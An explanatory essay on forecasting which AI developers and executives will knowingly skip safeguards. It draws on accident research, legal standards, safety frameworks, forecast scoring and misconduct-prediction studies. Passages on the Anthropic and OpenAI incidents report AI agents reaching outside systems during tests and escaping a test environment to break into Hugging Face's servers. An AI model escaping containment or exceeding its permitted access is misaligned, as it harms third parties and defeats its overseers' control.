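# Predicting which AI developers or executives will take dangerous shortcuts

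## What is a dangerous shortcut, and what does it mean to predict one?

A dangerous shortcut in AI development is a decision to skip, weaken or rush a safeguard, made by someone who knows, or has been told, that the safeguard protects others from serious harm. The safeguard may be a test that a model has to pass before release, or a closed network that keeps the model off the internet while engineers test it. Predicting such shortcuts means estimating how likely a particular company, executive, employee or government is to take one. These predictions matter most for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They choose and operate most of their own safeguards, and outsiders usually learn what happened afterwards, from the companies themselves.

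### Shortcuts, mistakes and accidents

The psychologist James Reason began to study deliberate rule-breaking after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. His chapter *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, in *The Human Contribution*, separates errors from violations, which are usually deliberate departures from safety rules without any wish to do harm. The Chernobyl operators, for example, switched off safety systems on purpose but did not mean to blow up the reactor.

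A dangerous shortcut resembles a violation, but it need not break a rule. A developer can drop a safeguard that no rule required, or change the rule first, and still know what the safeguard was for. A shortcut also need not cause harm. Reason thinks the Chernobyl operators had probably broken rules with impunity before, and he thinks the same of the crew of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open. Counting only disasters therefore misses many shortcuts, perhaps most.

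Criminal law sorts conduct by the actor's state of mind. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, a person acts recklessly by consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligently by failing to notice such a risk when they should have. A dangerous shortcut is at least reckless, so honest mistakes do not count, even negligent ones.

The words "or has been told" make the definition broader than the Code's. Under the Code, a person counts as knowing something if he is aware of a high probability that it is true, unless he actually believes it is not. An executive who read a warning and sincerely disbelieved it would not have "known". The wider wording suits prediction better because investigators can check whether an executive received a warning but not whether he believed it. But it will also include some executives who had good reasons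 to reject the warning.

When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed for a stock-market listing, it described what looks like an honest mistake. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), four of Anthropic's models reached outside computer systems during safety tests because a testing partner had left internet access on, although the instructions required it to be off. By Anthropic's account, nobody chose to run that risk. It would have been a shortcut if someone at the partner had noticed the open connection and let the test continue to save a day.

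An accident can also happen despite due care. For example, a developer might seal off a test network, hire outsiders to try to break out of it, and watch the test throughout, yet the model might still escape through a software flaw that nobody knew about. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI's account of that incident shares one element with the hypothetical one, since the company said that the agents had found a previously unknown vulnerability, the Associated Press reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

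California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, classifies the same event differently. He sued OpenAI in November 2026, and his office alleges that the company was "knowingly" testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). This allegation fits the definition of a dangerous shortcut almost exactly. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major lab has identified, and that OpenAI takes it seriously. No court has ruled on the claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

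OpenAI has said that its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" during the test, as Gioino (2026) reported in *'We can't trust them completely'*. Testers can have a good reason for this, because they can't measure a model's dangerous capabilities while it refuses dangerous requests. Whether OpenAI took a shortcut depends less on that decision than on how well the company had sealed off and monitored the test environment, and whether anyone had warned that the environment wasn't secure.

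### Accepted risks and safety frameworks

A person can also run a serious risk openly and for a good purpose, as surgeons do. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* quotes the Model Penal Code's reporter as saying that someone who serves a proper purpose may create even a substantial risk without being reckless. The commentary concedes that nobody can define precisely which risks qualify. For AI companies, there is at least a written standard to start from.

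That standard is the safety framework, a developer's published policy stating which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the organisation that introduced the idea in 2023. In a typical framework, the company names a threat, such as a model that helps a novice make a known biological weapon. It then sets a capability threshold, the point at which a model would make that threat markedly worse, and commits to testing its models at stated times. Once a model reaches the threshold, the company must add certain protections, usually stronger security against theft of the model and limits on what users can do with it. Nine of the twelve companies also state conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development.

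OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is an example of an openly accepted risk. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the company gave the model the highest cyberattack rating in its Preparedness Framework, "critical", which means that the model can carry out advanced attacks on its own. That rating requires OpenAI to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, not eliminate it, and the company released the model with the rating public. The decision may have been wrong, but it was a shortcut only if OpenAI also left out a safeguard it knew mattered. A loosely written framework makes this distinction harder to draw, because almost any release will comply with it.

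California has given these documents legal force. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework and comply with it. Forecasters can therefore judge the developer against a written standard, but the developer may change that standard if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

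### From an accusation to a forecast

To test a claim like "Company X is reckless", a forecaster has to specify an actor, an act, a period and the evidence that would settle it, because the claim as worded cannot turn out true or false on any particular date. Forecasters write the rule for settling it, called the resolution criteria, before the event.

An alleged shortcut can be as specific as failing to publish a promised risk rating. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, in which it committed to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, says in a complaint that OpenAI has published no tiers with its major releases since then and has therefore broken SB 53. OpenAI told Fortune that it is "confident" in its compliance. Anyone can check the documents that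 accompany a model for the tiers.

A forecast on the same pattern might read: "Between 1 January and 31 December 2027, company X will release a new frontier model without publishing, by the day of release, every risk rating that its safety framework calls for. The answer is yes if the framework in force on 1 January requires a rating and the company's website lacks it on release day." One forecaster can put 30 per cent on that and another 5 per cent, and someone uninvolved can score both forecasts a year later. The forecast fixes the version of the framework because otherwise the company could turn a yes into a no by editing the document.

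The forecast question leaves out part of the accusation. It would resolve yes if a rating were missing, even if the test had been run and the rating was omitted through a clerical error. To cover the shortcut itself, the criteria would also have to include proof that the developer acted knowingly, such as a court finding, an admission or a dated internal warning, and that kind of evidence comes late or never.

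Much of the information that becomes public comes from the companies themselves. Bonta speaks of 80 known incidents at OpenAI, and IBTimes UK points out that the company reported these itself. A developer that looks hard for its own failures may therefore seem worse than a rival that does not look. "We can't trust them completely to tell us about the safety of models," Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI told reporters, according to Gioino. A forecaster often has to choose between a question that is easy to settle but slightly off topic and a directly relevant one that may stay open for years.

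### Whose shortcut?

The actor in a forecast can be a person, an organisation, a government, or "at least one of them". Forecasting a person's conduct requires knowing who will make the decision, but in an organisation there may be no such person. In Reason's account of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, management had refused to pay for warning lights on the bridge, two officers had to supervise three widely spaced operations, and the captain took silence to mean that the doors were shut. A forecast that the company would eventually send out an unsafe ship could have been right even if a forecast about any one of these people was wrong.

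Shortcuts by governments need a separate standard. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so the statute is little help in forecasting whether that government will rush a safeguard.

The chance that at least one developer takes a given shortcut can be much higher than the chance that a particular developer does. If each of five developers has a 10 per cent chance of taking it in a year, and their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. If all five would give way together under the same pressure, it is only 10 per cent. A forecaster can therefore be fairly confident that some developer will take the shortcut without knowing which one. Evidence about the whole industry may also be easier to get. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised and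 aggregated report each year on critical safety incidents, which could help to settle a question about the industry but not one about a named company.

The most useful target depends on who is asking. A board wants to know about its own executives, and an employee deciding whether to report a concern wants to know about his managers. Regulators ask about companies. For example, fifteen states demanded answers from OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. An insurer covering several developers may care as much about the chance that any of them causes a loss.

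Rival developers' interest in predicting shortcuts is the most awkward, because a developer that expects its rivals to cut corners has a reason to cut its own. The prediction can therefore help cause the conduct it describes. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes earlier work by Amanda Askell and colleagues on the "race to the bottom on safety", in which all developers would gain if all cooperated but each believes it would do better by defecting.

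### How to score a forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives each of five companies a probability of releasing a model during the year without running a test it had promised, and two of them do so.

| Company | Forecast | Skipped the test? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | yes | 0.09 |
| B | 0.50 | no | 0.25 |
| C | 0.30 | yes | 0.49 |
| D | 0.20 | no | 0.04 |
| E | 0.10 | no | 0.01 |

The base rate is the share of the whole group that engages in the conduct, which here is two in five, or 40 per cent. In practice, a forecaster has to estimate it from earlier years or similar industries. The estimate is unreliable because there are so few frontier developers. One more offender among these five would raise the rate to 60 per cent.

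The Brier score is the average of the squared errors, where an event that happened counts as 1 and one that did not counts as 0. Lower is better. The five squared errors sum to 0.88, which gives a score of 0.176. Quoting the 40 per cent base rate for every company would have scored 0.24, so this forecaster did better than the base rate. This comparison is essential when the conduct is rare. If only one company in twenty skips the test, a forecaster who gives every company a zero chance of skipping it scores 0.05, which looks impressive, without identifying the company that will.

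AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures only how well a method ranks companies by risk, so a method can score well while misjudging how risky each company is. It is the chance that a randomly chosen offender received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen non-offender, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The two offenders and three non-offenders in the table make six pairs. Company A outranks all three non-offenders, and C outranks D and E but not B, so the forecaster ordered five of the six pairs correctly, for an AUC of 0.83. Halving every forecast would leave the order and the AUC unchanged but worsen the Brier score to 0.244, slightly worse than forecasting the base rate for every company.

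Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. If a forecaster gives each of fifty events a 20 per cent chance, about ten should occur; if twenty-five do, the forecasts were far too low. Five companies are too few to check calibration. Some published forecasts cannot be checked at all yet. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Saeri, Graham and colleagues, reports that a panel of 272 experts gave a 16.6 per cent chance that competition between developers or states would lead to catastrophic harm within five years. The researchers caution that such numbers summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies.

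### Character, pressure or chance

People who accept this still disagree about where to look for evidence. Some look to character and record. Reason writes that habitual rule-benders are comparatively easy to identify. They tend to be young men with a high opinion of their own skill, and they are more likely to have a history of incidents. Others look to pressure and incentives. They can also cite Reason, who argues that the Chernobyl operators had been given a task that made violations inevitable. Felstead thinks that competition may push AI companies towards unsafe haste whatever their public commitments. The parties to the California lawsuit are divided in a similar way. Bonta blames OpenAI's "internal culture", while the company told CBS News for *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* that every major lab faces the same challenge. Sceptics doubt that either kind of evidence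 can predict a single decision. They think it may show how often people in a certain position cut corners, but not what a particular executive will do next month. Reason makes a similar point when he borrows Willem Wagenaar's phrase "the impossible accident" for disasters whose combination of causes nobody involved could have foreseen. But predicting an accident is different from predicting the decision to break a rule, which the crews in his examples had probably made many times before.

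## How well can misconduct by a particular person be predicted?

There are too few AI executives to test a prediction method on, so the best evidence comes from fields with thousands of cases and known outcomes. Researchers have tried to predict which psychiatric patients will become violent, which financial advisers will cheat their clients and which police officers will abuse their powers. Their methods rank people by risk clearly better than chance. But usually, most of the people they flag don't offend in the period the prediction covers.

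### Experts and formulas

*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes two ways to turn facts about a person into a prediction. In the clinical method, an expert considers the facts informally, perhaps with colleagues, and reaches a judgement. The mechanical method uses a formula or fixed procedure to produce the answer. A parole officer who reads a file and decides that the prisoner seems dangerous is using the clinical method. If she adds two points for each earlier conviction and looks up the total in a table, she is using the mechanical one.

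The American psychologist Paul Meehl compared experts' predictions with those of formulas in a 1954 book, and concluded that the formulas usually did at least as well. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled the studies of human health and behaviour that had accumulated by 2000. Formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate than experts on average, but their advantage was substantial in only 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis. Experts seem to be good at gathering relevant facts but worse at combining them into one prediction.

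### Violence

Courts and hospitals use violence predictions to decide whom to release, so researchers have tested these predictions heavily. *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) reviewed nine common tools across 73 samples, with 24,847 people in 13 countries. Some tools calculate a probability from fixed facts, while others give an assessor a list of risk factors and let her judge whether the risk is low, moderate or high. The researchers counted everyone rated moderate or high as flagged, and compared the ratings with who offended over the next four years or so.

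The tools designed to predict violence ranked people moderately well, with a median AUC of 0.72. They flagged 92 per cent of the people who later became violent, but also 64 per cent of those who did not. As a result, only 41 per cent of the flagged people went on to commit violence (the positive predictive value).

The 41 per cent figure is less impressive than it looks, because violence was common in these samples. The median base rate was 32 per cent, so an assessor who flagged everybody would have been right about a third of the time. The tools were more useful for clearing people, since 91 per cent of those they rated as low risk did not become violent. Fazel and colleagues conclude that the tools can sort people roughly into groups but cannot safely decide individual cases. They point out that scores for predicting heart disease have similar AUCs. However, a false positive for violence,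 unlike one for heart disease, can keep someone locked up.

The same review found that tools relying on fixed historical facts did no better than tools that ended in a structured judgement, which complicates Meehl's conclusion. Unaided opinion may therefore be the weak method, and an expert who has to work through the same list for every case may lose little by not using a formula.

Eleven years later the results were no better. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, including Fazel, 2023) reviewed 50 studies of 36 tools, covering 10,460 people who had left secure psychiatric hospitals. For violent reoffending, the pooled AUCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.72 across tools. The reviewers rated 49 of the 50 studies as having a high risk of bias, partly because only one had checked calibration. Without that check, a hospital cannot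 tell whether a high-risk patient's chance of violence is 10 per cent or 40. Nearly all the studies also measured violence by new criminal offences, so they missed violence that never reached the police or the courts.

### Advisers and police officers with a record

Financial advisers and police officers resemble AI executives more than psychiatric patients do. They hold professional jobs in organisations with rules, and breaking those rules harms other people.

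Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, assembled the public records of about 1.2 million American advisers from 2005 to 2015. The records come from FINRA, the securities industry's self-regulatory body. Many entries don't indicate wrongdoing, so the researchers counted only six of the 23 categories as misconduct, including criminal and regulatory offences and customer disputes that ended in the customer's favour. In an average year, 0.60 per cent of advisers acquired a new misconduct entry, and 7.28 per cent had at least one on their record.

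Advisers with a past offence were five times as likely as the average adviser to offend in a given year. The researchers compared advisers at the same firm, in the same county and in the same year, so differences between honest and dishonest firms can't explain the gap. A past offence raised the yearly risk by 2.40 percentage points, while passing an exam to work as an investment adviser raised it by only 0.31.

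The risk also lasted for years. In the first year after an offence, 11 per cent of advisers offended again, and in the ninth year 1.5 per cent did, still more than double the average. Some of the early repeats may be one long-running case recorded twice, but that is unlikely to explain an entry nine years later.

An adviser's record is informative because misconduct is concentrated in a small group. Of the currently registered advisers with an offence, 27 per cent had two or more. Egan and colleagues calculate that only about 2 per cent would have had a second if offences occurred at random. They contrast this with medical malpractice, which is about as frequent per year but eventually involves more than half of American doctors. A record does little to distinguish one person from another when most of the profession has one.

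In *Predicting Police Misconduct*, Stoddard, Fitzpatrick and Ludwig (2024) used the Chicago Police Department's records to build a machine-learning model that estimated each officer's chance of misconduct over the following two years. They had 113,768 yearly observations of officers between 2010 and 2018, covering complaints, use of force, arrests, attendance and assignments. They scored each officer with a version of the model trained on other officers, so that memorising an officer's history could not inflate the model's accuracy. They counted on-duty misconduct, such as excessive force or a wrongful arrest, only if investigators had upheld the complaint, and 1.9 per cent of officers had such a finding in a two-year period.

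The model had an AUC of 0.75 for on-duty misconduct and 0.68 for off-duty misconduct, such as domestic incidents. The 1 per cent of officers with the highest on-duty scores, about 120 people, were 6.7 times as likely to offend as the average officer, but only 12.3 per cent of them, or about 15 people, did.

These scores depended mainly on past events, whose number mattered more than their seriousness. An officer with a long run of minor incidents was a greater risk than one with a single serious incident. Complaints that investigators had not upheld also helped predict later ones that they did uphold. A simple count of complaints works fairly well. The 10 per cent of officers with the most complaints account for about 35 per cent of later misconduct, according to the South Seattle Emerald's (2024) summary of the study. Many departments destroy or restrict unproven complaints, arguing that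 they could damage an officer's career over something that never happened. The Chicago results show that discarding these records makes predictions less accurate, though they don't refute that objection.

Predictions based on misconduct records also depend on how well complaints were investigated. Chicago upheld only 3.1 per cent of on-duty complaints over the whole period. Stoddard and colleagues worried that well-connected officers might escape findings against them, so that the model would partly be predicting "clout". From 2017 the city upheld far more complaints, probably because of body cameras and a reformed investigating agency. The researchers therefore trained one model on the older data and another on the newer data, and tested both on the later period. Of the officers whom only the newer model flagged, 22.1 per cent later committed misconduct, against 6 per cent of those whom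 only the older model flagged. Poor investigations had hidden some of the riskiest officers, although the older model still did better than chance.

### Why a record predicts, and why most offenders lack one

Past misconduct is usually the best single indicator because it reflects several causes. Someone with a record may have a lasting willingness to break rules, or may still be in a job with the same temptations and weak supervision. About half of the American advisers left their firm within a year of an offence, but 44 per cent of those who left found another job in the industry within a year. They tended to move to firms that already employed more people with records. A forecaster can use the record without knowing how much of the risk comes from the person and how much from the job, but anyone trying to prevent the next offence needs to know this.

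Most offenders in a given year still have no record, because most advisers have none. At the average rates that Egan and colleagues report, about 7,280 of every 100,000 advisers have a record, and 600 will offend this year. Advisers with a record offend at five times the average rate, so 3 per cent of them, or 218, will offend this year. The other 382 offenders, nearly two-thirds of the total, have clean records. If the industry expelled everyone with a record, it would remove roughly a third of this year's offenders, and 97 of every 100 people it expelled would not have offended this year.

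Similarly, the 5 per cent of Chicago police officers with the highest risk scores included only 22 per cent of those who later committed on-duty misconduct. A large group at low risk can produce more cases than a small group at high risk, which epidemiologists call the prevention paradox. A clean record is therefore weak evidence that an executive will not take a shortcut, especially if he has never held a job in which he could take one.

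### The base-rate calculation

Meehl and Albert Rosen explained in 1955 why a fairly accurate test can still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose that 5 per cent of a group of 1,000 people will commit some form of misconduct, and that a method flags 70 per cent of the offenders and 20 per cent of everyone else. It will flag 35 of the 50 offenders and 190 of the 950 others, so only 35 of its 225 flags, or about 16 per cent, will be right.

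If the base rate falls to 1 per cent and the method stays the same, it flags 7 of the 10 offenders and 198 of the 990 others, so about 3 per cent of the people it flags are offenders.

| | 5% base rate | 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Offenders among 1,000 people | 50 | 10 |
| Offenders flagged | 35 | 7 |
| Offenders missed | 15 | 3 |
| Non-offenders flagged | 190 | 198 |
| All flags | 225 | 205 |
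| Positive predictive value | 15.6% | 3.4% |
| Offenders among those not flagged | 1.9% | 0.4% |

In general, if *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of offenders caught and *f* the share of non-offenders wrongly flagged, then

positive predictive value = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

When *b* is small, nearly everyone is a non-offender, so even a low *f* can produce more false flags than there are offenders. Catching more offenders barely makes the flags more accurate, and reducing false flags helps much more. At a 5 per cent base rate, a method that caught every offender but flagged 20 per cent of non-offenders would be right in only 21 per cent of its flags. For half of its flags to be right, a method that caught 70 per cent of offenders could flag no more than 3.7 per cent of non-offenders at a 5 per cent base rate, and 0.7 per cent at a 1 per cent base rate.

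At the 5 per cent base rate, the method classifies 795 of the 1,000 people correctly, fewer than the 950 a forecaster would get right by predicting that nobody would offend. It is still informative, because a person it flags is three times as likely to offend as the average person and eight times as likely as someone it does not flag.

The 70 and 20 per cent in this example are optimistic compared with actual research. A method with those rates has an AUC of 0.75 even if it only gives a yes-or-no flag. The Chicago model barely reached that figure with its full ranking of officers, and the violence tools in the two reviews fell short of it.

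### What does not carry over to AI leaders

Only a few dozen people decide whether a frontier developer keeps or drops a safeguard. If there were 40 of them and 5 per cent took a particular kind of dangerous shortcut each year, there would be two cases a year, and researchers would need half a century to collect a hundred. The Chicago researchers had about 2,000 officer-years followed by on-duty misconduct to learn from, and they still warn that smaller police departments have too few officers to train their own model. Ogonah and colleagues excluded studies with fewer than 100 patients from their pooled estimates, and all the AI leaders in the world might not make up a sample that large.

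AI executives' safety decisions are also rare and unlike one another. A police officer makes arrests regularly, and an adviser recommends similar products to many clients, so their future decisions will resemble their past ones. An AI executive may decide only once whether to release a model before a test is finished. Any later decision of this kind will involve a different model, other safeguards and perhaps a new rival. Whether the executive cut a corner the first time is relevant, but nobody has measured how relevant.

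The main obstacle to a formula for AI leaders is that nobody has compiled the outcomes it would need. There is no equivalent of FINRA's register where an independent researcher could look up who knowingly skipped a safeguard. These executives also have some control over what their companies disclose, which is a worse form of the "clout" problem in Chicago. Borrowing a formula from another profession would not help, because without outcomes nobody could check whether its weights still held. Studies of chief executives cover a more similar group of people, but not the same decisions. More data might not be enough either. In the Fragile Families Challenge, a scientific contest, rich data on children's lives yielded weak predictions of how individual children would fare.

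The missing outcomes also leave the base rate unknown, and the share of flags that are correct depends on it. If 40 per cent of AI leaders take some minor but deliberate shortcut each year, 70 per cent of the flags from the method in the example would be correct. If 1 per cent take a shortcut that could kill people, only 3 per cent would be correct. Accusations of general recklessness may therefore be much easier to get right than predictions of the specific acts that people fear most.

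A board or a regulator could still use structured judgement, assessing every executive against the same written list. The Chicago results suggest that the list should include repeated small departures from the rules as well as famous scandals. Fazel and colleagues give some reason to think that such a list would predict misconduct better than unaided opinion. But assessors would have to choose the items by analogy with other professions, and they could not tell whether the list caught 70 per cent of offenders or did no better than chance until enough outcomes were known.

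## Do executives' past conduct and personality show who will take dangerous risks?

Chief executives rarely take personality tests for researchers, and would have good reason to give flattering answers if they did. Researchers who want to compare hundreds of executives therefore use public clues, such as court records, house purchases and photographs in annual reports. Some of these clues are more common among executives whose companies commit fraud or make unusually bold decisions. But the differences are small, and nobody seems to have checked whether any of the clues predicts a decision to skip a safeguard. For AI leaders, there is also testimony from colleagues, much of it about Sam Altman of OpenAI.

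### Measuring executives at a distance

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weak Corporate Culture Creates Risk of Inaccurate Financial Reporting* (2017) lists several measures researchers use: an executive's use of personal pronouns, signature size, legal infractions, luxury goods, and whether he keeps his own money in a narrow range of investments. Researchers who use legal records and luxury purchases assume that people behave at work much as they do at home, so someone who ignores speed limits may also ignore accounting rules. Supposed signs of narcissism include a large signature, a full-page photograph, frequent use of "I", and a wide pay gap between the chief executive and the next-best-paid manager.

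Researchers usually judge executives' overconfidence by how long they hold share options, which give them the right to buy the company's shares at a fixed price. An executive's salary and reputation already depend on the company, so a cautious one would use the options once they were well in profit, sell the shares and spread the money across other investments. An executive who holds the options for years presumably expects the share price to keep rising.

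All these measures may reflect something other than the executive's personality. A designer may have chosen the photograph, and the board sets the pay. An executive may keep his stock options because selling would alarm investors. Legal records are better evidence of what a person did, although they also depend on where police were looking for offenses.

### Legal records, spending and infidelity

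Davidson, Dey and Smith (2015), in *Executives' “off-the-job” behavior, corporate culture, and financial reporting risk*, looked at executives' legal infractions and their ownership of luxury goods, which they treated as a sign that an executive lacked frugality. Chief executives and chief financial officers with a legal record were more likely to commit fraud, while extravagant ones were not. But extravagant chief executives ran companies with looser controls, where other insiders were more likely to commit fraud and honest reporting errors were more common.

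For AI companies, the second result may be more useful. A chief executive who tolerates weak checks on everyone else can make shortcuts more likely without taking any himself. In that case, a forecast of shortcuts would be right about the company but wrong about him.

Researchers who link executives' legal records to fraud can count only the fraud that someone detected. Investigators may look harder at executives who already have a record, or find cases against them easier to win. Either would make a record seem more predictive than it is.

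*Personal infidelity and professional conduct in 4 settings* (Griffin, Kruger and Maturana, 2019) used an indicator of infidelity that investigators could not have known about. In 2015 hackers released the customer data of Ashley Madison, a website for married people seeking affairs. The researchers matched paying customers' names and billing addresses to police officers, financial advisers, people whom the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had sued over alleged white-collar crimes, and senior executives. In the first three groups, they compared people accused or found guilty of misconduct with similar people who had little or nothing on record.

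| Group | Comparison group | Paying users, misconduct group | Paying users, comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 960 Chicago police officers | Officers in the same district | 2.9% | 1.3% |
| 1,319 financial advisers | Advisers at the same firm and in the same county | 3.3% | 1.4% |
| 613 SEC defendants | Advisers in the same county | 4.1% | 2.3% |
| 569 SEC defendants | Chief executives and finance chiefs based nearby | 4.0% | 1.8% |

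For executives, Griffin and colleagues checked whether shareholders had brought a class action over the company's securities or its accounts had turned out to be misstated. At least one of these happened in 5.6 per cent of company-years. The probability was 5.6 percentage points higher, or roughly double, if the chief executive or finance chief had already paid to use the website.

The researchers also tested whether the website data reflected the company's culture instead of the individual. Use of the site by other top executives was unrelated to corporate misconduct, and firm-wide use was unrelated to misconduct by financial advisers. The link between executives' own use and misconduct remained after the researchers accounted for executives' legal infractions, so infidelity seems to add some information that those infractions don't. Among advisers with no earlier misconduct for a forecaster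 to use, paying users had about three times the odds of offending.

Even so, website use is nearly useless for picking out individuals. Griffin and colleagues chose one comparison adviser for every offender, so half their sample were offenders. In that sample, 3.3 per cent of offenders and 1.4 per cent of comparison advisers paid for the site, so about 70 per cent of paying users were offenders. In the whole industry, about 0.6 per cent of advisers acquire a misconduct entry each year, so at the same rates of use only about 1.4 per cent of paying users would be offenders in a given year. Flagging paying users would also miss the 97 per cent of offenders who never paid, and its AUC is about 0.51.

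The police comparison also exaggerates the difference by leaving out officers with two to four complaints, none of them upheld. The misconduct group had at least one upheld complaint or at least five complaints in total, and the comparison group had no upheld complaints and at most one of any kind. Leaving out doubtful cases like these makes any indicator look better. The complaints run from 2010 to 2018, while the website data stop in 2015, so some officers may have joined the site after the complaints against them.

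The results for executives don't rely on the artificial half-and-half sample, but they rest on few people. Only 47 of 2,654 chief executives and 48 of 2,797 finance chiefs were paying users. At the average rates, about 89 of every 100 company-years under such a leader would have no lawsuit or misstatement. The researchers' count also wasn't limited to knowing misconduct, because a lawsuit is only an accusation and a misstatement can be an honest mistake.

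No board could use this indicator, because it came from stolen data. Griffin and colleagues defend their use of the data by noting that it is now public. But a regulator who wanted the same information about AI executives would have to investigate their marriages, and the information would be a weaker signal than past misconduct.

### Narcissism and overconfidence

In the best-known study of narcissistic executives, Arijit Chatterjee and Donald Hambrick (2007) examined 111 chief executives of American computer hardware and software companies. They measured narcissism by combining the prominence of the chief executive's photograph in the annual report, his prominence in press releases, his use of the first person in interviews, and his pay relative to the second-best-paid executive. According to the summary in *Narcissism at the CEO–TMT Interface* (Junge and colleagues, 2024), companies with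 more narcissistic leaders changed strategy more, made more and larger acquisitions, and had more extreme performance. On average they did no better or worse than other companies.

The study is evidence about boldness. A taste for big bets might lead an AI executive to accept larger dangers, but an acquisition is lawful, visible to shareholders, and does not involve ignoring a warning. The sample also contained no companies selected for misconduct, so the study provides little evidence about how often narcissistic leaders break rules.

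Later reviews make even the business findings less certain. Cragun, Olsen and Wright (2019), in *Making CEO Narcissism Research Great*, pooled the research and identified five methods of measuring narcissism in chief executives. They found common themes but mixed results, which may depend on the method used. A newer meta-analysis of 124 studies by Pavlína Honsová, Aleš Kubíček and Daniela Pauknerová could not establish whether narcissistic leaders help or harm company performance, according to *Is a Narcissistic Boss an Asset or a Liability for a Company*, from their employer, Prague University of Economics and Business. Honsová says signature size and the space a chief executive takes up in annual reports are unreliable measures of narcissism.

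These reviews show that an outsider can't confidently diagnose narcissism from an annual report. Narcissism may still be harmful, because a bad measure can hide a real effect. The trait may also be too common among founders of frontier AI developers to distinguish the careful ones from the reckless ones, since nearly all of them may have the grandiose belief that they are the right person to build the most important technology in history.

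It is clearer how overconfidence can lead to misconduct. In *Executive overconfidence and the slippery slope to financial misreporting* (2012), Schrand and Zechman studied 49 companies that the SEC had pursued over their accounts. In about a quarter of the cases, the misstatement met the legal standard of intent. They place many of the famous frauds in this group, including Enron, Tyco, Adelphia and HealthSouth. In the other three-quarters, the first misstatement reflected optimism that was not necessarily dishonest.

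Suppose a chief executive expects sales to recover and approves accounts that assume they will. If sales don't recover in later years, he has to either admit the whole shortfall at once or misstate the accounts again, this time knowingly. Schrand and Zechman argue that overconfident executives are more likely to end up in this position because they are more likely to make the first optimistic error.

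The one-quarter and three-quarters figures cover only companies that got caught. They leave out executives whose optimism proved justified, who never had to choose between confession and fraud, and presumably some who chose fraud and escaped. Researchers also have to infer what an executive believed when he approved the first set of accounts, usually from documents that someone else wrote later. The study therefore explains how an honest executive can become dishonest, but it doesn't give the probability that a particular overconfident executive will do so.

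### Is accounting fraud like a safety shortcut?

The slippery slope applies fairly easily to AI. A developer might promise customers a model in June because its managers sincerely expect the safety tests to take six weeks. If the tests turn up a problem in May that will take another month to investigate, shipping without finishing the investigation would be a dangerous shortcut, even though the promise was honest. On this view, a forecaster should pay attention to optimistic promises as well as dishonest ones, and especially to what an executive did the last time he had to miss a deadline.

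The comparison with accounting fraud is weaker in other respects. Accounting fraud is illegal and depends on concealment, whereas a developer can sometimes drop a test openly and lawfully. A fraudster knows the figures are false, but an AI executive who drops a safeguard may think the warning was mistaken, or that the world will be safer if his company stays ahead of a less careful rival. Legal records and infidelity seem to capture a willingness to break rules and promises, so if they predict any safety shortcuts, they probably predict the concealed ones. Overconfidence might better predict shortcuts that an executive takes openly because he is sure nothing will go wrong, though nobody has the data to test either guess.

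### The evidence about Sam Altman

Colleagues and journalists have documented Altman's conduct in unusual detail. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member, assembled about seventy pages of internal messages to persuade other directors that Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, should not be running it. According to Tech Brew, one of his memos opens with a list of behaviors in which Altman allegedly shows "a consistent pattern", starting with "Lying".

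The board dismissed Altman that November. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024), published in Fortune, covers a later interview in which Helen Toner, one of the directors, explained the decision. She said that for years Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented events at the company and sometimes lied outright. She said the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She also accused him of lying to other directors to force her out after she co-wrote a paper that was more favorable to Anthropic's approach to safety than to OpenAI's. Each time the board raised a concern, she said, he had an innocent-sounding explanation. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

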